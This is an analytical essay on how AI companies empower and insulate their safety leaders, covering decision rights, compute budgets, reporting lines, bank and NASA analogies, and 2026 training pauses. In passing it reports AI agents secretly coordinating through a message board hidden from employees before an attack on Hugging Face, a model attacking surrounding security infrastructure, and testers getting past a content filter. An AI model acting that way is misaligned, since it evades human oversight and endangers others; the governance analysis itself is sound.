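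Other studies had similar results. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and found that more financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance. They suspected that overconfidence was the reason. Director independence, however, was associated with less risk-taking, both in a cross-country analysis by the IMF (2014), which looked at the number of board members independent of management, and in the US draft, which looked at the share of independent directors.

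How much of this applies to AI companies is debatable. The bank studies are about directors, who supervise, whereas a safety leader works on the models every day and has safety as the main duty. "Financial expertise" in these studies also means familiarity with finance, so the AI equivalent is knowing how to build models rather than how to manage their risks. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found significantly better performance at those whose boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept. So the bank evidence doesn't show that knowledge of risk management is useless, and if anything suggests OpenAI's advertisement put too little weight on it.

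The point about incentives applies better to AI companies. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. A safety leader with a lot of equity gains from a successful launch much as a shareholder does. A company therefore shouldn't assume that hiring a better expert will make it more careful, even if that expert is honest.

### Who else could judge the candidates

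A board could choose the safety leader, or at least approve the choice. Landier and colleagues recommend that boards help choose key executives, not only the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a qualified member in Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. A committee like his could question a finalist closely about how to read an evaluation.

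But chief executives influence boards as well. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that as the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive rises, boards monitor less, pay the chief executive more and become less likely to remove them for poor performance. Directors who meet the formal test of independence may still owe their seats to management, and *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022) describes how chief executives can favour outsiders with particular kinds of expertise. It is often impossible to check who recommended a director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found that US companies did not disclose who recommended 74% of their new independent directors. Where companies did disclose this, executives had proposed 20% of the new independent directors.

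A regulator could assess candidates, as British regulators do for senior bank managers, or a company could ask a panel of outside experts. The panel could go beyond an ordinary interview by giving each finalist the files on several past launches, without the outcomes, and asking which ones they would have stopped. The answers would show how well the candidates tell safe launches from unsafe ones and, separately, how much risk they would accept. The chief executive might still prefer a permissive candidate, but the board would know this and could give that leader's approvals less weight.

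A panel of outsiders would judge a safety leader's technical skill better than their organisational skill, which depends on people the panel has never met. The company would also have to show the panel confidential files. The best-qualified experts have often worked for an AI company or would like to, so someone other than the chief executive would need to choose the panel.

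## Mandate: what a safety leader can decide

A safety leader's mandate limits what they can do, even if an independent panel picked them. A mandate is the powers, resources and scope that a company formally gives to a role. The main part is usually a decision right, which is a defined power over a particular decision, such as whether to release a model. Formal powers can differ from real influence, as the remark about Madry suggests, but they are easier to check because companies publish many of them.

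### The ladder of decision rights

The table lists six decision rights, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the safety leader can do | What management must do to go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | See the plan and the test results before the decision | Nothing |
| To advise | Make a recommendation that the decision-maker has to hear | Hear it |
| To require written reasons | Make management record why it is overriding the advice | Write the reasons down |
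| To approve jointly | Withhold a signature that the release needs | Persuade or replace the leader |
| To veto, subject to appeal | Block the release until a higher body rules | Win the appeal |
| To stop work at once | Halt something already under way and explain afterwards | Get the halt lifted |

The order is only rough. Joint approval and a veto differ in what happens when the leader does nothing. A release that needs the leader's signature is held up if the leader is ill or undecided, while a release subject to a veto goes ahead unless the leader acts. Joint approval can also be stronger, since there is no appeal, but it gives the leader little power if the chief executive can appoint a replacement who will sign.

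### One release under each right

Cedar, an invented company, plans to release a model on Thursday. The model can coach a beginner through laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, so Cedar has added a filter to block requests for this help. On Monday, testers get past the filter in 6 of 200 attempts. The safety leader wants three weeks to retrain the filter. The chief executive doesn't want to lose three weeks of sales, and thinks a 3% failure rate is tolerable because Cedar bans users who keep trying.

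A safety leader with only a right to be informed reads Monday's results, and Cedar releases the model on Thursday. If the leader also has a right to advise, they send a memo on Tuesday, but the chief executive reads it, disagrees and releases the model on Thursday as planned. Customers get the same model in both cases, though the memo may matter later if something goes wrong and someone asks who knew.

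Now suppose the chief executive has to give written reasons. The case for release depends on the bans, and while drafting it the chief executive realises that nobody has checked whether a banned user can simply open a new account. Cedar still releases on Thursday, but it asks for proof of identity from anyone who wants help with laboratory work. That is a real improvement for an hour's writing. (A less conscientious chief executive would write two vague sentences and change nothing.)

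Under joint approval, Cedar can't release on Thursday without the leader's signature, so the two bargain. The leader is worried about the laboratory features, which most customers don't use. They agree to release the model the following Monday with those features switched off, and to turn them on once the new filter passes its tests.

If the leader has a veto, they block the release on Tuesday, the chief executive appeals, and the board meets on Friday. The directors might uphold the veto, impose a compromise, or overturn it. If they overturn it, Cedar releases the same model on Saturday instead of Thursday. The veto has then delayed the release by two days and added a second opinion, and the value of both depends on the board.

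The right to stop work adds little to a release veto before a model is released, but a lot once people are using it. Suppose 500 pilot customers already have the model, and at 11 p.m. a tester finds a phrasing that gets past the filter most of the time. A leader with the right to stop work could switch off the pilot within minutes, while one who can only veto releases would have to phone the chief executive, who may be asleep.

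In this example, the release date changes only when the chief executive needs someone else's consent. Written reasons change the terms of the release, but only because the chief executive takes the exercise seriously.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety staff have a right to advise on releases. The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also keeps a record of the group's reasoning and publishes its own reasons for major releases, which comes close to a requirement of written reasons. But the framework does not oblige the chief executive to answer or mention the group's objections. The group does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This power is useful because a model outside the framework is exempt from the whole review.

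OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 on safety cases would give the head of safety a veto over frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team must write a safety case before such a run starts or continues, covering alignment training, the sandbox that contains the model, and live monitoring. Someone else writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the safety case. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

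OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to change them. Neither 卜 nor IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports whether the chief executive can overturn a veto. It is also unclear how separate the vetoes are, because Saachi Jain's manager, Mia Glaese, is a vice president of research who might hold one of the others.

On paper, OpenAI's head of safety may soon have more power over a training run than over the release of the resulting model. This makes some sense after the attack on Hugging Face. But testers can find some dangers only by examining the finished model, and at that stage the head of safety can only advise on whether to release it.

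OpenAI gives several teams something like a right to stop work already under way. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alerts that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under the September guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI can act on a decision to pause through the system described in its *Control Room*, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

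OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the version of 15 April 2025 still appears to be current. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In September it rated Astra Critical, apparently without having published the update.

Anthropic's safety leader has more formal power over releases. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term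 Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity and elect most of the board.

The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. These interpretations can matter a great deal. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and let some continue under stricter controls. Whether that counted as a halt depended on the interpretation of the rule, and the framework gives management the final say.

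Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of its decisions afterwards. But both must explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger to what other companies' models already make unavoidable. This argument is tempting because almost any developer can make it, so the extra check is well placed.

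However, the policy does not specify who decides if the chief executive and the officer disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer's role in joint approval may be little more than advisory, since the chief executive could take the trouble to replace an officer who refuses. Anthropic can also start using a new model internally between two Risk Reports, in which case the next report reviews that decision only afterwards. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions may cover such cases, but the policy does not define that word.

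Google DeepMind gives the release decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. The framework named several councils that could review the company's plans, including its AGI Safety Council, but no individual safety leader. Later versions may differ, and it is unconfirmed whether any one person at Google DeepMind can block a release on safety grounds.

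| Company | Decision | Safety role | Right | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of a model | Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Chief executive or delegate decides; board can reverse |
| OpenAI | Frontier reinforcement learning run | Head of safety | Veto, being put into practice | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Work under a top-priority alert | Safety, security and research teams | Stop work | Unconfirmed |
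| Anthropic | Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Responsible Scaling Officer | Joint approval with the chief executive | No tie-breaker named |
| Google DeepMind | General release at a critical capability level | Corporate councils | Approve, in the February 2025 version | Unconfirmed |

### Computing power as part of the mandate

Cedar's safety leader had grounds to object only because the testers made 200 attempts to beat the filter. With a tenth of the computing time, they might have made only 20, and if the filter fails 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that none would have succeeded. The leader would then have signed, seeing no reason to object. A safety leader's mandate should therefore include resources as well as decision rights.

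OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models.

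These sources are anonymous, and people from a team that has just fallen apart may not describe it neutrally. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could have meant to deliver most of the computing power later, but it disbanded the team in less than one year, and the team could not have used anything delivered after that.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year (an invented rate), that amount would be under 7% of the total in 2024 and about 2% in 2025. A fixed share of each year's computing power would have grown with the models the team was supposed to make safe.

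More importantly, the team apparently had to ask for its chips. If someone else can refuse those requests, the team can only advise on its own resources. For the 20% to be a real part of the mandate, it would have needed a schedule, an agreed way of measuring it, and someone outside the competing research teams who could release the chips.

The question has become more pressing since then, because safeguards now use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is separate from the earlier 20%, which was a grant of computing power. A head of safety who can demand monitoring but has to ask research executives for the chips will sometimes get less monitoring than planned, especially in the weeks before a launch.

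Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for resources. Anthropic's officer oversees the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy sets no figure or separate budget. An officer who thinks the resources are insufficient therefore still has to persuade whoever controls them.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Nearly all of these rights come from documents the companies wrote themselves. Fortune (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, though European law requires frontier developers to have a policy of that kind. OpenAI (2026) has included relevant parts of the framework in the document it wrote for Californian and European law, but OpenAI can still change the practices that go beyond the law's requirements.

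The two companies differ in who can change these rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes recommendations, and management then decides in the usual way. The chief executive can therefore amend the rules that apply to the chief executive, unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process is harder to abuse, but it still takes place entirely within the company's own institutions.

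According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk before it rewrote its release rules in 2025. Under the new rules, it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. To do so, it would have to confirm the competitor's release rigorously, judge that following suit would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, and keep them more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but a safety leader who had relied on the old limit would now have to argue about each of them.

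Anthropic made the more important change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions included what the company describes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". On its face, this meant pausing if Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, but the old rule allowed some flexibility. Under an earlier version, if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready, the company would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means in the meantime. Under a footnote in version 2, Anthropic might also lower the safeguards it required of itself if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

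Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

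Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

One reply is that the remaining promises don't cover the most likely case. If three companies are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and it has no duty to delay when the evidence is unclear.

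Another reply is that every developer can make the same argument. If each continues because the others would, they all continue, including any that would have preferred to stop. Anthropic has a good answer, which is that a promise to be careful if the others are careful gives competitors a reason to join, whereas a company that has promised to pause regardless has nothing left to offer them. But this only works if the companies can check each other's safeguards, and so far they mostly can't. The older policy was also already a compromise, with a footnote that loosened the promise only in response to what a competitor was doing or about to do. Anthropic could have kept that arrangement, because by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

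The change also weakened the Responsible Scaling Officer's position in a dispute with the chief executive. Before February 2026, an officer who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule, and a chief executive who wanted to proceed would have had to dispute the finding, invoke the footnote about competitors or ask the board to change the policy. The officer still has the right to approve jointly, but the standard is now looser. The two weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and an officer who objects has to convince the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits.

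The current policy does, however, involve more people. The board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, and since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. Whether the officer is better off overall depends on how the directors and trustees would vote, which nobody knows yet. A fixed rule is probably more useful to an officer who is the only one objecting.

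A company decides for itself when a rule in its safety framework has become unworkable, often when the rule is about to put it at a disadvantage. This matters more as governments come to rely on these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies accountable from outside.

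### Would a veto do more harm than good?

The usual objection to giving safety leaders a veto is that it would make them too cautious. People blame them for a disaster they approved, but needless delays like the one at Birch usually go unnoticed. OpenAI's framework seems to reflect this worry. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group has no power to "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

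The safety leader is biased toward delay, but the chief executive is biased toward release. Suppose a bad release would do $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million delay would prevent it. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). A safety leader who counts all of the harm but only a fifth of the cost of delay will delay whenever the chance is above 0.1%. A chief executive who counts the whole cost but only a tenth of the harm, because most of it falls on outsiders, will release whenever the chance is below 5%.

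At a 0.3% chance of harm, the leader's veto blocks a release that should have gone ahead. The delay costs $50 million and avoids $30 million of expected harm, a net loss of $20 million. At a 3% chance, a chief executive who faces no veto releases a model that should have waited, at a net expected cost of $250 million. With cases like these, needless delays would have to be more than twelve times as common as reckless releases before the veto did more harm than good.

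The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. A safety veto would make no sense for a product whose worst failure is a week of customer complaints. The calculation therefore supports a veto only over severe risks, which the frameworks already cover.

Giving more people a veto makes over-caution worse. If each of the three office-holders in OpenAI's training guidelines wrongly blocked 5% of safe runs, independently of the others, the company would lose 14% of its safe runs. The true figure would be lower because all three would read the same safety case and often make the same mistakes, but those shared mistakes would also mean that the second and third vetoes caught fewer unsafe runs.

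Allowing appeals limits the damage a single over-cautious leader can do, and a deadline prevents obstruction by delay. For example, the Safety Advisory Group could have ten days to object, after which management could treat silence as consent. Management would then not need its present power to decide without the group at any time.

A harder objection to answer is that people will hide things from a safety leader with a veto. A team that fears a veto can delay the test it is worried about, understate the result, or argue that the rules don't cover its model. People may well be more candid with an adviser who can't stop them.

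How much a team gains by hiding results from the safety leader depends on what happens when the leader has seen nothing alarming. If the leader only has a veto, the work goes ahead by default, so the team benefits from concealing a bad result. If the team needs the leader's signature, or has to make the case for safety itself, providing too little evidence counts against it. Even then, the team might leave out one bad result and submit plenty of other evidence, so the leader needs direct access to the raw results, not just summaries. OpenAI's guidelines contain several measures of this kind. 卜 reports that the company is to keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, and to give auditors enough access to check the safety case for themselves.

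The guidelines also make the executives in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家 reports that this will count in their performance reviews. That should encourage them to produce a sound safety case, but it could also encourage them to underreport incidents, since that is the easiest way to keep the recorded number low. If OpenAI starts counting this in performance reviews before it introduces the tamper-proof records, it may learn less about its own models than it does now.

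## Independence: reporting lines, and safety inside or outside research

If OpenAI's performance reviews are going to count safety incidents, it matters who reviews the safety leader. Since July 2026 that has presumably been Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. A person's reporting line is the chain of managers who set their goals and pay and decide whether they keep their job. A person is independent to the extent that the people whose work they judge don't control their judgement, budget or tenure.

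A safety leader has independence of judgement if the people under review can't dictate or edit the assessment. The leader has independence of budget if those people can't withhold the staff and chips the assessment needs, and independence of tenure if they can't dismiss or demote the leader, or cut the leader's pay, for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

A person can have one of these without the others. A tenured professor can publish almost anything without losing the job, but needs a grant to run an expensive experiment. A consultant paid in full in advance has the money, and nobody edits the report, but the client decides whether to hire the consultant again. According to the 2025 advertisement, OpenAI's head of preparedness would make high-stakes technical judgements in a job the company could end at any time.

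OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may be only partly independent, even in its judgement. OpenAI describes it as a "cross-functional" group of company leaders. That range gives the group useful expertise, but some members may be reviewing work from their own departments, which would make them less independent.

Weak job security also tends to erode judgement, because a leader who expects to lose the job over a blunt memo may write a milder one without being told to. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 complained of roughly this effect on their former colleagues. The company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, but the company also decided what counted as a breach, whoever is right about the facts.

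Independence is also different from power. An auditor may be independent in all three respects and have no right to stop anything. A safety leader with a veto may still work for the person it is meant to restrain.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work into three lines. The first line is the people who take the risks, which at an AI company means the research and product teams. The second line oversees them by setting limits, testing their work and challenging their plans. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

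At Cedar, the invented company whose filter failed 6 of 200 tests, the first line built the filter and the second line attacked it. An internal auditor would find out who chose to run 200 tests, whether the testers left out any awkward results, and whether the chief executive saw the 6 failures before approving the release. The auditor would not attack the filter again.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the model in 2020. The revision lets a company combine the first and second lines or keep them separate, but requires internal audit to be independent of management. That standard permits OpenAI's merger of safety and research, but the merger makes internal audit much more important, because one executive now manages both the people who take the risks and the people who check them.

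In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed ways for AI companies to adopt the three lines of defense model. He expected that companies would then find risks that nobody was covering and manage risks better, and that boards would be able to oversee management more effectively.

OpenAI's monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face had a gap of the first kind. OpenAI concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every use of a model with tools. An auditor could find this gap without knowing much machine learning, by asking for a list of every activity in which a model can use tools and then asking who monitors each one.

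In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued specifically for the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors could tell a board how much risk the company is actually taking, since the board otherwise hears mostly from managers who want to look competent. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it only works if the auditors can recognise bad practices. Finding such auditors is a serious problem for an AI company, because people who can judge a sandbox or a capability test are scarce and most of them prefer building things to auditing.

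Banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis, and this didn't protect them. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that the system had blurred responsibilities and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. Giving these staff enough standing to win an argument is much harder than putting them on an organisation chart.

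OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have internal auditors whatever they think of Schuett's proposal, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. But an audit team set up to satisfy a stock exchange will probably spend most of its time on financial controls unless the board also tells it to look at training runs.

### The case for working inside research

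A safety team outside research usually learns about a model only after it has been trained. By then the company has spent the money and set a launch date, and it can only release the model, delay it or add filters. A safety team inside research can change the training plan. Mark Chen made essentially this argument for the July merger in the memo to staff.

The argument for putting safety inside research is stronger for AI than for a bank, say, because much of the work of making a model safe happens in training, and an inspector at the end of the process can't do that work. OpenAI attributed the better behaviour of its model Astra to changes that ranged from the first stage of training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. In tests that simulated the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after the surrounding security infrastructure 56%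 of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor.

Safety and research staff also need many of the same tools. OpenAI's newer monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text the model produces at each step. Building and maintaining such a system requires people who understand the model's internals, and they tend to work in research.

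A defender of the merger could add that the older arrangement had hardly covered itself in glory. OpenAI staff disclosed in August that the company's agents had cooperated for months before the attack by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported. Safety staff who worked more closely with the people running those agents might have noticed sooner. (They might also not have, since the people running the agents hadn't noticed either.)

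### The case for separate management

A research executive succeeds by producing better models quickly. If that executive also manages the safety leader, they set the safety leader's goals, write the performance review and recommend the bonus. This can cause trouble even when the executive acts in good faith. For example, "cut evaluation time by a third" is a reasonable goal when evaluations are slow, but it also makes thorough testing look like poor performance.

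The research executive also hears objections first, and can settle them before anyone more senior knows about them. This is often good management, but the chief executive then hears that "safety is comfortable with the plan" without learning that the safety leader wanted six weeks and got two.

Suppose a company's models have 100 flaws a year, of which 80 are easy to fix and 20 would delay a launch. A safety team inside research sees 90% of the flaws because it is close to the work. It reports all the easy ones it sees, but only half of those that would delay a launch, because reporting them would make its manager miss a deadline. A team outside research sees only 60% of the flaws but reports all of those. A third team sits with the researchers but has its own management. It sees 80%, because people are a little more guarded around it than around the first team, and reports all the flaws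 it sees.

| Team | Cheap flaws reported | Costly flaws reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside research, managed by research | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Separate from research | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Inside research, managed separately | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The first team reports far more flaws than the second and would look better in any annual summary. It does worse only on the costly flaws, which a company is most tempted to overlook. With these figures, a separate team catches more of the costly flaws whenever a team managed by research would report fewer than two thirds of those it sees. The true reporting rate is unknown at every AI company, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it, because an unreported flaw leaves little trace.

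Arguments for integrating safety staff into research are mostly about where they work, including what they see, which tools they share and which meetings they attend, while arguments for separation are mostly about who pays and promotes them. A company can have safety staff work alongside researchers and still have someone outside research write their performance reviews. Chen's reasons for the merger support having the two groups work together, but give little support to putting a research executive in charge.

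One decent reply is that access depends on trust, and researchers may stop inviting colleagues who belong to a different hierarchy. If the team in the third row saw fewer than 45% of flaws, it would catch fewer costly ones than the team that reports to research. Another is that separation only moves the conflict up to the chief executive, who also wants to launch on time. This is true, but the chief executive at least hears the safety leader's objection directly, and has to answer for an accident as well as a delay. The safety leader would have to report to the board to escape the conflict altogether.

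### Risk officers at American banks

The best statistical evidence again comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to measure the standing of risk officers at about seventy large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. For each bank and year, they built an index that included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

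They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk", the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and higher return on assets in the next, other things being equal. Banks that had scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. So the safer banks didn't give up profit by being cautious, at least over this period.

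Using the previous year's index deals with the simplest worry, that banks promoted their risk officers in response to the same year's losses. It doesn't rule out that a bank's general caution leads it both to hire a strong risk officer and to avoid bad loans. Pay is also an odd measure of independence, because although it shows that the bank takes the officer seriously, a highly paid officer has more to lose.

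Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines directly in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They found that when a US bank's chief risk officer reported to the board, its shares lost significantly less value in 2007 and 2008 than when the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Its return on equity also held up better. Again, this is a correlation, and the study measured financial performance, not safety.

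Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, whereas standing and a reporting line to the board were associated with less. This pattern is fairly suggestive, and an AI company that copies only one thing from the banks should probably copy the reporting line.

The comparison with banks has limits. Banks have long records of defaults and can price a bad loan, so a risk officer can often prove a point with last year's numbers. A safety leader who fears something that has never happened has no such record to use, so their standing in the company matters more, and it is harder to tell whether their objection is wise or timid.

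### NASA after *Columbia*

NASA's situation is closer to an AI company's, with rare catastrophes, new technology and constant pressure to launch. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried to get images of the wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

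The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in the first volume of its *Report* (2003), blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam strike. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. The programme controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them. It was also under heavy pressure to reach a milestone in building the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

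After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office under the head of NASA, and the agency created one. The *Columbia* board found that this office had no direct authority over the shuttle program's own safety staff. The office was independent of the shuttle managers but had little power over them.

The board therefore called for an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board cited the US Navy's submarine programmes as an example of how such separation could work.

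The power to decide what counts as an anomaly stands out for AI companies. Foam had come off on earlier shuttle flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI company could do the same with an agent that slightly oversteps its instructions, so it would help if someone outside the launch team decided when the overstepping was too much.

In 2003 NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests on problems across the agency. Around the start of 2005 it introduced a technical authority under the chief engineer, with named "warrant holders" who each answered for a technical field. Within about two years NASA replaced that system with separate reporting chains for engineering, safety and health, run largely through its regional centres.

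This later design resembles the third row of the table above. A project's chief engineer works beside the project manager every day, but belongs to a different chain of command and gets funding from outside the project. If the two disagree, the dispute goes up one level at a time, if necessary to the head of the agency. But the project manager keeps final responsibility for the project, and the directors of the regional centres have an incentive to accommodate projects, because projects bring them work. NASA gave up some of the independence that the board wanted so that the chief engineers would know what was happening in their projects.

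NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, used their new independence before the launch of the shuttle *Discovery* in July 2006. Both recorded a "no-go" because they were worried about foam on parts of the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal further, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew and came back safely.

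One safe flight doesn't show who was right, because even a launch with a 1% chance of disaster usually goes well. But everyone knew who had objected and why, and Griffin had to defend the choice in public. Although the two officials did not constrain NASA in the sense used earlier, their independence made the override visible to outsiders, who can't expect the same at an AI company.

### Four decisions to slow down in 2026

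AI companies stopped or delayed their own work several times in 2026. Those who favor placing safety staff inside research can cite these decisions as evidence that such staff have influence, and critics can answer that events forced the companies to slow down. Outsiders cannot tell from these cases whether a safety leader prevailed over managers who still wanted to go ahead, because any such argument stayed private.

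| Decision | Announced | Who decided | Safety leader's known public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and some work on Astra | 7 and 18 August | No person named | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | 25 September | No person named | None known about the pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No person named | Saachi Jain explained the model's faults |
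| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | 30 November | Announced by Dario Amodei, chief executive | None known |

**The August pauses.** OpenAI paused two kinds of work that summer, and people often confuse them. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also froze any work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and announced this freeze on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evening before, it had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity.

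On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week halt to reinforcement learning as finished, so it must have begun by about the 4th, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the start in July. The framework's rule about Critical models can therefore explain the freeze on Astra, but probably not the earlier halt, unless early test results had already alarmed people. The attack on Hugging Face is the likelier trigger. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported, but it also conceded that the incident had made the work more urgent.

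Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke for the company at the briefing, and Forlini's account quotes no safety leader. OpenAI may simply prefer to send its most senior scientist to meet the press, but that still leaves no evidence of what Jain recommended, or of whether the pause was longer or shorter than she wanted. OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its frontier research, and it did not restart its largest run until 28 August.

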